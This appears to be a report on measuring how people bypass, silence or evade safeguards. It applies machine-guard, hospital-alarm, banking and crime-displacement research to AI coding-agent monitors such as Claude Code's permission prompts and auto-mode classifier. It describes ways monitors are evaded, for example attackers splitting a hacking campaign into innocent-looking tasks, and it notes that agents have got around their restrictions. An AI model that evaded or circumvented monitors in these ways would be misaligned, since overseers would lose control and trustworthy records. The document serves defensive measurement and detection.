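The IFA matrix has been used for years with little evidence that it predicts anything. Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah (2020), in *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards*, found no published test of it. They tested their own tool, which draws on ISO 14119 but covers machines already in use. It lists 72 incentives in five groups: ergonomics, productivity, the machine or its guards, behaviour, and the company's climate.

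Five safety practitioners applied the tool to 18 machines and 37 activities in four Quebec plants. Workers bypassed the guards in 20 of the activities, most often for productivity. One wire-drawing machine shows why DGUV requires rating a guard by its worst task. Workers did not bypass its interlocked guard during three activities, including inspecting the wire, but did when they took the machine apart, adjusted it or cleaned it.

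Haghighi and colleagues report 82% satisfaction with the tool. This is the average share of "yes" answers that four volunteer companies gave to questions such as whether the tool was easy to use, and it doesn't measure accuracy. The 20 activities out of 37 aren't a bypass rate, because the companies concentrated on machines and tasks where they knew of or suspected bypassing.

A bigger problem with using such a tool before installation is that its two highest "probability" levels apply only when workers already bypass the guard. A high rating therefore partly records what is already happening. The practitioners' feedback shows that the tool helps people find and discuss incentives, but the study doesn't show that they could have forecast the 20 bypasses.

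### What changes when the safeguard is an AI monitor

The matrix's main questions should also work for software, because they concern people who want to finish a job. An engineer who can't do a task with the monitor on will look for a way to do it with the monitor off, just as a machinist would. The factory percentages don't apply to software, so a firm that needs a bypass rate should measure one in its own coding tools.

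A machinist who disables an interlock endangers their own hands, and German operators still underestimated that hazard. An engineer who turns off a monitor bears less of the risk, because it falls mostly on the company's data and its customers. The same saving in time could therefore tempt the engineer more, although none of these studies measured that.

A monitor is also less predictable than a guard door, which blocks the same movement every day and can stay in a factory for twenty years. A monitor may allow a command one day and block a similar one the next, and its developer can retrain it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's classifiers. A firm would have to repeat the assessment after each significant update.

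The matrix's biggest gap is that it covers only what someone would gain by disabling the safeguard. An engineer can also open another agent on a private laptop, whereas a machinist can't easily take a two-tonne workpiece elsewhere. The firm should add a column for what someone would gain by moving each task. This could change which tasks are most concerning. Debugging is easy to move if the engineer can copy the code. Incident response is much harder to move because the private laptop probably has no access to the live service, so an impatient engineer is more likely to switch the monitor off.

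The matrix also treats every incentive to bypass the monitor as a design fault, which makes sense only for work the firm wants done. A thief who uses a coding agent to copy customer records would gain a lot if the monitor were disabled, but the firm doesn't want to make that task easier. The firm should leave such tasks out of the matrix and judge separately how well the monitor resists attack.

The firm could also test whether its ratings predict bypassing, a test missing from the machine safety literature. Before turning on blocking, it would rate each team's tasks for the incentive to bypass the monitor and set the ratings aside. Three months later, it would compare them with each team's rate of unchecked sessions. If security testers and on-call engineers bypassed the monitor no more often than documentation writers, the ratings would be a poor guide to where the firm needs to redesign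 it.

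## Checking whether the monitor is still switched on and heeded

To compare its forecast with what engineers do, the software firm has to know which sessions ran without the monitor and whether anyone paid attention to it in the rest.

Each way of disabling or ignoring a monitor leaves a different trace:

| What people do | What to record | A harmless explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the monitor off | Bypass rate | The work ran in a test environment where nothing could be damaged |
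| Silence its alerts | Time from alert to response | The alert went to someone who was off duty |
| Raise thresholds or exempt commands | Every change to the settings, with its date and author | The old rule kept blocking harmless work |
| Approve without reading | Override rate and time taken to approve | Nearly all the alerts are wrong |

The *bypass rate* is the share of machines, sessions or users for which the safeguard has been switched off, and it can vary greatly depending on the unit counted. Suppose 250 of the firm's 5,000 monthly sessions run unchecked, and each is an overnight job of 1,000 tool calls. Those sessions make 250,000 of the firm's million calls, so the bypass rate is 5% by session and 25% by call. The rate by call is the better guide to risk, because any unchecked call could do harm.

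A monitor can't log calls it never receives, so the firm needs a second count from a system that keeps running when the monitor is off. One source is the model provider's record of the tool calls its model requested. If the provider counts 1,000,000 calls and the monitor's log accounts for only 800,000, including those exempted by design, then 200,000 ran unchecked. The firm should keep both counts where its AI agents can't alter them, because agents have also got around restrictions placed on them.

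Changes to settings are harder to judge, because a looser setting may be a sensible correction. The firm can test a new setting by replaying actions it already knows to be dangerous. If the monitor used to stop 83 out of 100 and now stops 40, the new setting is letting through dangerous actions that the old one stopped. The firm should also record how long each exemption lasts, because an engineer who adds one during an outage may forget to remove it. DGUV warns of the same problem with machine guards.

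The *override rate* is the share of alerts that people dismiss or approve. Response times help to interpret it, but only when compared across alerts. One second is enough to approve a command that runs the project's tests, but an engineer who also spends one second on a command that deletes a database probably isn't reading either.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic published several of these indicators for Claude Code in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default. Most of them describe the older arrangement, in which the coding agent asks the user for permission before acting.

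Users approved 97% of these prompts. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that many people click through by reflex, and points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because people may reject a plan that isn't what they wanted, whereas a permission prompt often concerns a step in work they have already agreed to. Anthropic also accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If one prompt in 100 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99%, so a 97% approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are careful or careless.

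The settings files give stronger evidence. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Such a rule can be harmless if it covers only the command that runs the tests, for example. But 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any code in a language such as Python, which Anthropic regards as practically equivalent because a Python script can delete files too. It is unclear from the announcement whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had given the agent almost unlimited permission; in the second, about a quarter of all users had.

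Some users removed the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 25% is the better measure of how often users bypass prompts, because the 62% combines people who once clicked "don't ask again" for a test command with people who never see a prompt. But the 25% excludes unattended runs, where users are presumably more tempted to remove prompts because nobody is there to answer them, and it doesn't measure the share of tool calls that ran unchecked.

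These users were escaping constant requests for approval. For a firm whose monitor blocks actions, it would be more useful to know how many people leave auto mode after the classifier has stopped them, but the announcement doesn't include that figure. It does report that about 10% of sessions at Gusto since mid-May included a classifier denial. Anthropic offers this as evidence that auto mode has a real effect without slowing legitimate tasks, but a count of denials doesn't show how many of them were right. The figure is more useful as a baseline. If the share fell to 2% and nobody had updated the classifier, Gusto would have reason to check whether its engineers had found a way around it.

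### A test with planted commands

The approval rate didn't show whether people read the prompts, so Anthropic tested that. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

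The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Combining these totals with the published counts of where the two disagreed gives the full result:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have stopped only 943 commands instead of 937, because the testers missed 110 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

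People who met the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Growing inattention is the natural explanation, but the early and late groups may also have differed, because each tester saw only one planted command. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may have been overrepresented among the late cases unless the vendor chose the moment at random. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing was random.

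The company ran this study in support of its own product and published the results in the announcement that made the product the default. The testers were not risking their own code, and an engineer might read more carefully if a command would delete their own customers' records. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, so they should have been easier to catch than a subtle mistake. The classifier's 89% also comes from these planted commands, and the classifier did somewhat worse on the real overreaching actions in Anthropic's earlier tests.

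A reviewer also has to approve harmless commands. A tester who refused everything would have scored 100% on catching dangerous ones, and the announcement doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. Claude Code users in general reject 3% of prompts. If the testers refused ordinary commands at a similar rate, they would have been between four and five times as likely to refuse a dangerous one, which would mean at least some of them were reading the prompts.

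Anthropic also compared manually approved and auto-mode sessions from real use in May and June 2026, all of which its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. This agrees with the experiment, but users had chosen their own mode. If people kept manual approval for their riskiest work, the same kind of gap would appear even if they read every prompt.

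All of these results concern requests for approval, not hard stops. They are evidence about attention, but we can't use them to predict whether a blocked person will drop the task or find another way to do it.

### Alerts and alarms in hospitals

Hospitals have used dismissible warnings for much longer than software firms have. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn about an allergy, a clash with another medicine or a missing test. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018) cites a review in which prescribers overrode or ignored between 49% and 96% of alerts. The researchers observed 18 staff on three heart wards of a London hospital. Their abstract reports that prescribers overrode 69% of 199 alerts, but the results section gives 77 of 119, or 65%.

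Prescribers overrode 80% of the alerts that appeared during ward rounds and 51% of those that appeared at other times. The difference was most striking for an alert that asked them to assess the patient's risk of blood clots, which they overrode 14 out of 15 times on ward rounds and 6 out of 19 times outside them. On rounds, it appeared while junior doctors were entering prescriptions and trying to keep up, but they normally did these assessments in the afternoon. The hospital could probably have lowered its override rate by changing when this alert appeared, without changing anyone's attitude to safety.

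Bell and colleagues also interviewed the prescribers. Some said colleagues routinely entered the current date as the review date for an antibiotic, which made the review alert appear too early. One doctor described clicking through alerts without looking, then forgetting to press the override button for a potassium supplement, so the patient's prescription never went through. Alerts that prescribers routinely dismiss can therefore cause harm when someone forgets to override one.

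Staff have more ways to disable bedside monitors. *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* (Mwale, Pell and colleagues, 2025) reports observations of nurses on a ward for critically ill children. To reduce the beeping, the nurses moved alarm thresholds to high or low values, or turned the alarm off. They struggled to tell false alarms from real ones and began to ignore both. Yet staff liked the monitors, and reported spending 1.8 hours a day checking children, down from 3.3 hours before. Asking people whether they value a safeguard is therefore a poor way to find out whether they have disabled part of it.

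Loosening a threshold can also be good practice. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) studied Swedish emergency departments where nurses may adjust alarm thresholds to suit a patient. Staff complained that this rarely happened, which left them with many expected but useless alarms. An audit that treated every changed threshold as misconduct would discourage adjustments that reduce useless alarms.

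Researchers call the wider problem *alarm fatigue*, which is when people respond less to alarms after hearing too many. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found that staff with alarm fatigue may respond late, switch alarms off or turn down the volume. The studies most often measured alarm fatigue with questionnaires, and only six used observation or direct measurement. A firm whose systems already record every prompt and click can measure what people do directly, whereas hospital researchers have mostly had to ask them.

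The direct measurements from Sweden suggest that a heavy load of alarms slows staff less than their own accounts imply, at least for the most urgent alarms. Johansson and colleagues analysed 396,011 alarms from three emergency departments in October and November 2023. About 85% were technical alarms, such as those set off by a loose sensor. Staff confirmed half of the most severe alarms within 11 seconds, and half of the less severe clinical alarms within 132 seconds. Their response slowed by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour when the alarm was severe, and for every 4.8 when it was less severe. At those rates, 250 more alarms an hour, roughly the gap in technical alarms between 5 a.m. and the afternoon, would delay the response to a severe alarm by about two seconds and to a less severe one by about 52.

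Confirming an alarm doesn't necessarily mean helping the patient, and the researchers couldn't distinguish true alarms from false ones. Comparing busy hours with quiet ones could also miss fatigue that builds up over years. In the two larger departments an alarm went off every 30 seconds on average, and people who have worked there for years might react more slowly at every hour. Several of the 20 staff interviewed described ignoring alarms, and one nurse compared the alarms to the boy who cried wolf. Others believed colleagues still reacted quickly to severe alarms, as the timings suggest.

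The severe alarms in these departments have a distinct sound, which may help staff keep responding to them. Engineers get no such cue from a coding agent that shows the same permission prompt before listing files as before deleting a database.

### Telling bad alerts from careless people

A high override rate may mean that people ignore good alerts or that they correctly dismiss bad ones. At the 2% precision estimated earlier for the software firm's monitor, an engineer who made no mistakes would override 98% of its warnings, so penalizing overrides would mostly punish correct decisions.

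Reading a sample of the alerts can separate the two explanations. The firm should draw some alerts that people overrode and some that they heeded by stopping or changing the action. A reviewer who knows the work but didn't make the original decisions should then judge whether each alert pointed to a real danger, without knowing which alerts people overrode or how things turned out. For example, a reckless deletion could look reasonable to a reviewer who knew that the folder turned out to be empty.

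Suppose three teams each receive 1,000 warnings a month and override 900 of them:

| Team | Warnings about a real danger | Real dangers among the 900 overridden | Real dangers among the 100 heeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 (0.2%) | 18 (18%) |
| B | 200 | 180 (20%) | 20 (20%) |
| C | 20 | 18 (2%) | 2 (2%) |

Team A's engineers dismissed nearly all the false warnings and heeded 18 of the 20 real ones, so the firm should improve the monitor's alerts rather than change how the engineers respond to them.

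Team B has much better alerts, but its engineers ignore them. Real dangers are as common among the warnings they overrode as among those they heeded, as they would be if the engineers clicked at random. The firm would still need to find out why before blaming anyone, because the warnings might arrive at a bad moment, as the blood-clot alert did in London.

Team C gets too many false alarms, and its engineers don't distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones when they override warnings. A reviewer who read only the overrides could easily miss the second problem, because about 98% of them were harmless, which makes the team look like Team A. The problem shows up only when the overrides are compared with the heeded warnings. The firm should fix the alerts first, since people who know that 49 warnings in 50 are wrong have little reason to read the next one.

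In a random sample of 200 overrides, the reviewer would expect to find about 40 real dangers for Team B, four for Team C and probably none for Team A. Reading the sample takes ten hours at three minutes per override. Asking engineers to type a reason for each override takes less work but is less reliable. Bell and colleagues cite research in which prescribers' reasons weren't always appropriate, and their own interviews suggest that demanding a reason can break a prescriber's concentration.

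Where real dangers are very rare, the firm can use the tester study's method and occasionally change the text of a prompt to show a dangerous command that won't run. One test per engineer per quarter would give it 500 results, enough to estimate, to within about four percentage points, the share of these commands that engineers catch. The firm should tell staff about the tests but not when they will happen. It should also report results by team rather than by name, or engineers may learn to refuse anything unusual to be safe.

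### Inhibited gas alarms on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from a BP well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people. The US Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) describes how the crew had silenced part of the rig's gas detection system. According to the chief electronics technician, it was standard practice to set certain detectors to "inhibited", which meant they would still report gas to the control panel but wouldn't sound an alarm, so that false alarms didn't wake people at night.

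Accounts differ on what the crew had inhibited. Claims Journal (2010) took the technician's testimony to mean that the general alarm, which warns everyone aboard, was inhibited. The US Coast Guard says instead that the crew always had to activate the general alarm by hand. gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* (2011), a rebuttal from a shipping news site, objects that the bridge could still see a signal from any inhibited detector.

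The bridge did receive several gas alarms that night. Contrary to procedure, nobody sounded the general alarm after two detectors had activated. Nobody used the emergency shutdown for the engines, which may have ignited some of the gas. The officer on watch had no training in when to use it. The US Coast Guard lists the bypassing of gas alarms, along with poor maintenance and poor training, among the failings that made the disaster harder to prevent or limit. This is a weaker claim than saying the silenced detectors caused the deaths, and the alarms that did reach the bridge suggest that the bypassing was only part of the problem.

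The crew had also bypassed an automatic shutdown that cut power to a control panel when the panel lost the air pressure that kept gas out. This device was closer to a monitor that blocks. Opening the panel's doors could trigger it, and someone then had to clear and restart the panel. The chief electrician testified that a crew member had told him the device had "been in bypass for five years" and that "the entire fleet" did the same. In the gCaptain article, a former engineer at Transocean, the rig's owner, disputed the claim about the fleet and said he had always kept his own panels in automatic mode.

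Seven months before the explosion, auditors working for BP found that the fire and gas panel in the driller's cabin showed several faults and an override, which together left the detection system inoperable. The driller and assistant driller on duty didn't know, presumably because they had stopped noticing the information on the screen in front of them. The software firm could send its list of disabled monitors, with the age of each exemption, to someone who is responsible for the service but isn't delayed by the blocks. That person would have less reason than the engineers to get used to a five-year-old exemption.

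## Detecting work split to stay below a threshold

Even when operators leave a monitor on and heed it, it can miss harmful work that is split into smaller pieces. If the software firm requires a colleague's approval to delete more than 100 files at once, an engineer with 180 files to delete can avoid the wait by deleting them in two batches of 90.

Any rule that judges items one at a time creates an incentive to split work. Suppose each item takes c minutes to handle, and going over the limit adds a review of R minutes. A job takes c + R minutes in one piece and n × c minutes in n pieces, so splitting is faster whenever (n − 1) × c is less than R. If a deletion takes one minute and approval takes thirty, splitting the job into up to thirty pieces saves time. Lowering the limit doesn't solve the problem, because people who want to avoid review can use more pieces, and the rule catches more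 people who weren't trying to avoid it. A classifier has no size limit, but it has a similar weakness because each piece may contain too little evidence to look dangerous.

People often split work for reasons unrelated to avoiding review. A shop banks its takings every evening because the owner doesn't want cash in the till overnight. Programmers make small changes because colleagues can check them more easily, and coding agents work one step at a time by design. To detect evasion, a reviewer has to estimate how the work would have been split without the threshold.

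### Cash deposits under $10,000

Banks in the United States must report any customer who pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. Several deposits on the same day count together, but a customer can still spread a large sum over a week. Doing so to avoid the report is a crime called *structuring*. The definition in FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) covers any amount, any number of banks or days, and people acting together. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, according to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*.

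The money can be legal, because the offense depends on the customer's purpose. The government must prove that the customer split the transactions, knew that banks had to report large ones and intended to prevent a report. Bank records can establish the splitting, but not the knowledge or intent.

Investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, relied mainly on the pattern of transactions when they seized money. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (TIGTA, 2017), an audit by the agency's inspector general, examined a random sample of seizures from fiscal years 2012 to 2014. Among 235 cases with usable documents, 89% listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000, and 86% listed transactions on consecutive days. A busy restaurant could produce both patterns by depositing its cash daily.

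The auditors could identify the source of the money in 278 cases. The money was legal in 252 of them, and the IRS established tax violations in only 21 of those. The other 26 cases involved illegal money or some other illegal activity, so 47 of the 278 seizures, about 17%, involved a crime beyond the alleged structuring.

Some owners in the other 83% may have deliberately split their deposits to avoid the report because they disliked paperwork, which is still structuring. The IRS objected to the auditors' distinction because the law doesn't require the money to come from crime. But the seizure programme existed to disrupt criminal enterprises, and deposit patterns were a poor way to find them.

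In October 2014 the IRS stopped seizing legally earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations with such civil seizures were already falling, and they dropped from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 the next year. In 2025 FinCEN and four other federal agencies told banks that transactions near $10,000 don't by themselves require a suspicious activity report, and that a bank must have reason to suspect the customer is trying to evade the rule. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance* reports that a senior Treasury official called it inefficient and unnecessary to spend time reporting structuring data about legitimate businesses.

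### Measuring the excess below a limit

Economists can estimate how much a limit changes behaviour overall, without deciding who deliberately stayed below it, by looking for *bunching*, an unusual concentration of cases just below the limit. Researchers have often used this method to study public contracts, because many governments require a more demanding procedure once a contract's estimated value passes a set amount.

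Suppose a city must hold a full tender for any contract above $50,000. An analyst sorts a year's contracts into bands of $2,000 and plots the number in each. The plot shows a spike just below $50,000 and a dip just above it. The analyst then sets aside the four bands nearest the limit and fits a smooth curve through the rest, because including the spike would distort the curve. Extending that curve across the gap gives the number of contracts to expect if the limit didn't exist. In this invented example the curve is a straight line:

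| Estimated value | Expected contracts | Recorded contracts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000–42,000 | 120 | 119 | −1 |
| $42,000–44,000 | 115 | 116 | +1 |
| $44,000–46,000 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| $46,000–48,000 | 105 | 125 | +20 |
| $48,000–50,000 | 100 | 180 | +80 |
| $50,000–52,000 | 95 | 25 | −70 |
| $52,000–54,000 | 90 | 70 | −20 |
| $54,000–56,000 | 85 | 86 | +1 |
| $56,000–58,000 | 80 | 79 | −1 |

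The two bands below the limit contain 305 contracts, 100 (49%) more than the expected 205. The two bands above it contain 90 fewer than expected. If officials had only lowered their estimates, the excess and the shortfall should match, because each contract would move from one side to the other. Splitting removes one contract from above the limit and adds at least two below it, so it could explain the extra ten, although a difference that small could also be chance.

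About two-thirds of the contracts just below the limit would have been there anyway. The analyst can be fairly confident that officials are avoiding tenders but cannot tell which of the 305 contracts are involved. An auditor who accused the officials behind all of these contracts would be wrong about most of them.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the curve's. People like round numbers, so a spike at $50,000 might appear even without a rule. In *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, Marx (2018) warns that results can also be biased when an organisation's figures are related from year to year or when a limit causes some cases to disappear. He found that standard methods overestimated bunching among charities.

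### Avoiding stricter auctions in Colombia

A comparison group can replace some of the guesswork in estimating the curve. In Colombia, the limits depend on a public body's annual budget, so two similar bodies can face different limits if their budgets fall on either side of a boundary. The working paper *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025) used this difference to study about 120,000 national government contracts from 2018 to March 2024. Buyers with slightly larger budgets showed the distribution where the lower limit didn't apply.

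Every purchase had to go to auction, but larger ones required a more complicated type. The simplest auctions took about two weeks on average, the next type about four and the most demanding about nine. At the limit between the first two types, the researchers found an excess of contracts of 60% below and a shortfall of 57% above, both relative to the comparison group's contracts near the limit. Because these figures are similar, buyers probably lowered their estimates more often than they split contracts. At the higher limit, the excess was only 27% and the shortfall 48%. Ivars and Olave Cruz infer that buyers abandoned some purchases they couldn't manipulate. But splitting can also make the shortfall larger than the excess, because the pieces may be too small to appear near the limit. In the paper's example, a buyer facing a limit of $7,112 replaces one contract with two of $4,000.

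The researchers also searched for split contracts directly. They grouped a buyer's contracts if they were of the same type, fell within seven days of each other, differed by less than seven days in duration and had values within 30% of each other. They call this rule naive because more careful officials would escape it. It can also flag legitimate purchases, such as two similar batches of furniture that a ministry orders in one week. Near the higher limit, the researchers found more apparent splitting among the comparison buyers than among those subject to the limit. They think the comparison buyers had also manipulated some contracts, but ordinary repeat purchases could produce the same result.

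Around the lower limit, the manipulation had no clear effect on the number of bidders or on how often the same firms won. Other countries have had worse results. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform that let public bodies preselect potential contractors below new limits. Among manipulated contracts, the probability that the winning firm could hide its owners tripled. Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, found that a similar Hungarian reform led to higher prices and less productive contractors. The results probably differ because Colombian buyers who avoided the complicated auction still had to hold a simple one, whereas Czech and Hungarian officials gained much more freedom to choose the winner.

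Stricter review isn't always better, though. *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2019) found that US federal contracts under more scrutiny performed worse afterwards and that the extra rules discouraged some purchases altogether.

The software firm could apply the bunching method to its limit of 100 files. If it logged deletions for a month before enforcing the limit, it could use those records as the expected curve instead of fitting one. But the method works only if there is a size to plot and people know the limit. When a classifier blocks a request, the person who made it usually can't see how close it came to passing, so there may be no spike just below the threshold.

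### Reviewing a whole session or account

People who misuse AI models also split their work. In a November 2025 threat report, Anthropic described attackers who had broken a hacking campaign into tasks that seemed innocent on their own. A monitor that follows the whole session, as OpenAI's does, can evaluate such tasks together.

Suppose one project in 10,000 is harmful, and a certain kind of request is three times as common in harmful projects as in harmless ones. One such request raises the probability of harm from 0.01% to about 0.03%. Five different requests, each with the same ratio, multiply the odds by 3^5, or 243, which raises the probability to about 2.4%. A monitor that acts when the probability reaches 1% would therefore allow all five requests if it scored each one separately, but would stop the session if it scored them together.

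This calculation assumes that the five requests are independent evidence, which they rarely are in practice. Someone writing a backup program will ask about reading, encrypting and uploading files because the program has to do all three. After the first request, the other two should hardly raise the estimated risk. A session monitor that ignores this will mistake ordinary projects for harmful work split into pieces.

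Account-level review can connect work across days, but it can't connect work across accounts unless the provider also compares payment details or other identifying information. Connecting conversations reduces users' privacy, because a person who asks about an illness on Monday and employment law on Thursday reveals more through the two conversations together than through either one. The provider also has to keep the conversations long enough to compare them, which a hospital or law firm may not allow.

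Wider review also takes time. If a monitor rereads the entire session before each of 200 tool calls, it processes 20,100 calls' worth of text instead of 200. Reviewing after every twentieth call cuts this to 1,100, but up to twenty calls can run before anyone notices a problem. Even a monitor that reads everything immediately can't detect split work until enough pieces have arrived, and by then the agent has completed the early ones.

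Wrongly stopping a session is also more disruptive than wrongly blocking a call. If a session monitor wrongly stopped 0.5% of the firm's 5,000 monthly sessions, it would interrupt 25 sessions of 200 calls each. Those 5,000 calls exceed the 4,000 that the firm's existing monitor wrongly blocks one at a time. Running both monitors would produce both kinds of error. The risk of wrongly flagging an account grows with the account's age, because a longer history contains more unrelated requests that happen to look suspicious together.

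### What to check before calling it evasion

A reviewer who finds a suspicious series of small actions should first compare it with what the person did before any block. If an engineer deleted files in batches of fifty long before the firm set a limit, the batches are a habit. If the engineer deleted everything at once until a block last Tuesday and switched to batches ten minutes later, the limit probably caused the change.

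Even then, the engineer may not have been responsible. Claude Code prompts a blocked agent to look for a safer route, and the agent might reasonably decide that a smaller deletion is safer. The reviewer should check whether the user asked for smaller batches or the agent chose them, and whether the agent checked the files between batches. An agent that stops to inspect each batch may be responding to the block as intended.

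The reviewer should then check whether the pieces contribute to the same result. Ten deletions that together empty one customer database do, while ten deletions from unrelated test folders don't. If the pieces do contribute to the same result, the reviewer should judge them as a single request. If a colleague would have readily approved that request, the engineer may have evaded the rule without causing harm, and the firm should ask why approval was so slow that the engineer avoided it.

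Finally, the reviewer should ask the user for an explanation and check it. The IRS usually interviewed owners only after taking their money. Owners gave realistic explanations in 54 of the cases TIGTA examined, but in 43 of those the auditors found no evidence that investigators had considered the explanations. An engineer might explain that the database fails when a job deletes more than fifty records, which a colleague can quickly confirm. A malicious user can invent an excuse, so the reviewer should give more weight to verifiable details than to how convincing the story sounds. If the suspected harm is severe, the provider may need to pause the account before asking, because a question warns the user. It should then ask promptly, while an honest user can still recover the lost work.

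## Measuring whether a block moved behaviour elsewhere

If an operator splits a task into smaller pieces, a reviewer can reconstruct it because the pieces still pass through the monitor. If the operator moves the task to another tool, the monitor has no record of it.

To tell displacement from a real reduction, the firm has to count the same behaviour in the places people could have moved to. It also needs counts from before the block, because some engineers may always have used private laptops. It needs a similar group without the block for comparison, or it may credit the block with a fall caused by a quiet month.

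The comparison group must be one that the blocked behaviour could not move to. If blocked engineers ask colleagues in an unblocked team to run their deletions, the unblocked team's deletion count goes up. The blocked team then looks better by comparison, and the firm overestimates what the block achieved.

### The weighted displacement quotient

Police who clear drug dealers from one corner have to ask whether the dealers are now on the next one. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, proposed a simple statistic for this, the *weighted displacement quotient* (WDQ). It divides the change in the surrounding area by the change in the treated area, both relative to a comparison area:

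WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

A is the number of crimes in the treated area, B the number in the surrounding area and C the number in the comparison area. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after. Dividing by C removes changes that affected the whole city.

If the treatment worked, the denominator is negative, so a negative quotient means crime rose nearby, which suggests displacement. At −0.5, the rise nearby cancelled half the gain, and below −1 it was larger than the gain. A positive quotient means crime fell nearby too, which criminologists call *diffusion of benefits*.

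Suppose the software firm turns on blocking in one department and leaves a second department with a monitor that only logs. It counts risky deletions for a month before and a month after:

| Risky deletions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A: blocked department, through the coding agent | 400 | 220 |
| B: blocked department, typed by hand | 200 | 330 |
| C: comparison department | 500 | 550 |

Deletions through the agent fall from 0.8 to 0.4 of the comparison department's count (A/C), and deletions by hand rise from 0.4 to 0.6 (B/C). The quotient is 0.2 / −0.4, or −0.5. Without the block, the firm would have expected 440 deletions through the agent and 220 by hand. It recorded 220 fewer than expected through the agent and 110 more by hand, so half of the apparent reduction had moved to manual deletion. An analyst who ignored the comparison department would have seen a fall of 180 and a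 rise of 130, and concluded that nearly three-quarters had moved.

The sign of the quotient is meaningful only if the block reduced deletions through the agent. If deletions rose both through the agent and by hand, the quotient would be positive and look like diffusion of benefits. Bowers and Johnson therefore attribute displacement to a crime-prevention measure only when crime fell in the treated area.

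The quotient is also unstable when counts are small. If every number in the table were a tenth as large, six more or six fewer hand-typed deletions after the block would move the quotient to −0.77 or −0.23. An analyst would normally report a margin of error, but Wheeler (2018) explains in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions* that one can't be calculated for the quotient. He and a colleague published an alternative, based on differences, for which it can.

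The quotient also covers only the places someone chose to measure. *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing* (Cahill, 2011) applied it to housing projects that Milwaukee and Washington, D.C., had rebuilt. Cahill counted crime in two rings around each site, one extending to 1,000 feet and the next to 2,000. The Washington results pointed to diffusion of benefits, while some of the Milwaukee results pointed to displacement. But the Washington housing authority had moved the residents to places across the city, and Cahill had no record of where they went. If some crime had moved with them, her counts would have left it out, just as the firm's table leaves out an engineer who finishes the job on a laptop at home.

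### Crime that moves and crime that stops

*Situational crime prevention* means making a crime harder to commit in a particular setting, for example by fitting better locks. Like a monitor that blocks, it changes what people can easily do but not what they want to do, so crime could move elsewhere. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations that allowed 574 checks for such effects. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and diffusion of benefits in 27%.

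Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, offer two explanations for the second figure. Offenders may not know how far the extra risk extends, and they may overestimate how much less rewarding the crime has become. AI monitors could have a similar effect, since an engineer who isn't sure which tools report to the security team might be more careful in all of them.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, breaks the results down in *The Evidence on Displacement*:

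| What offenders might change | Number of checks | Displacement seen | Diffusion seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Displacement and diffusion are nearly tied overall only because of the first row. In the other 300 checks, displacement appeared in 28% and diffusion in 17%. An engineer who opens a different AI tool changes method more than place, so the favourable result for neighbouring streets may not apply to software.

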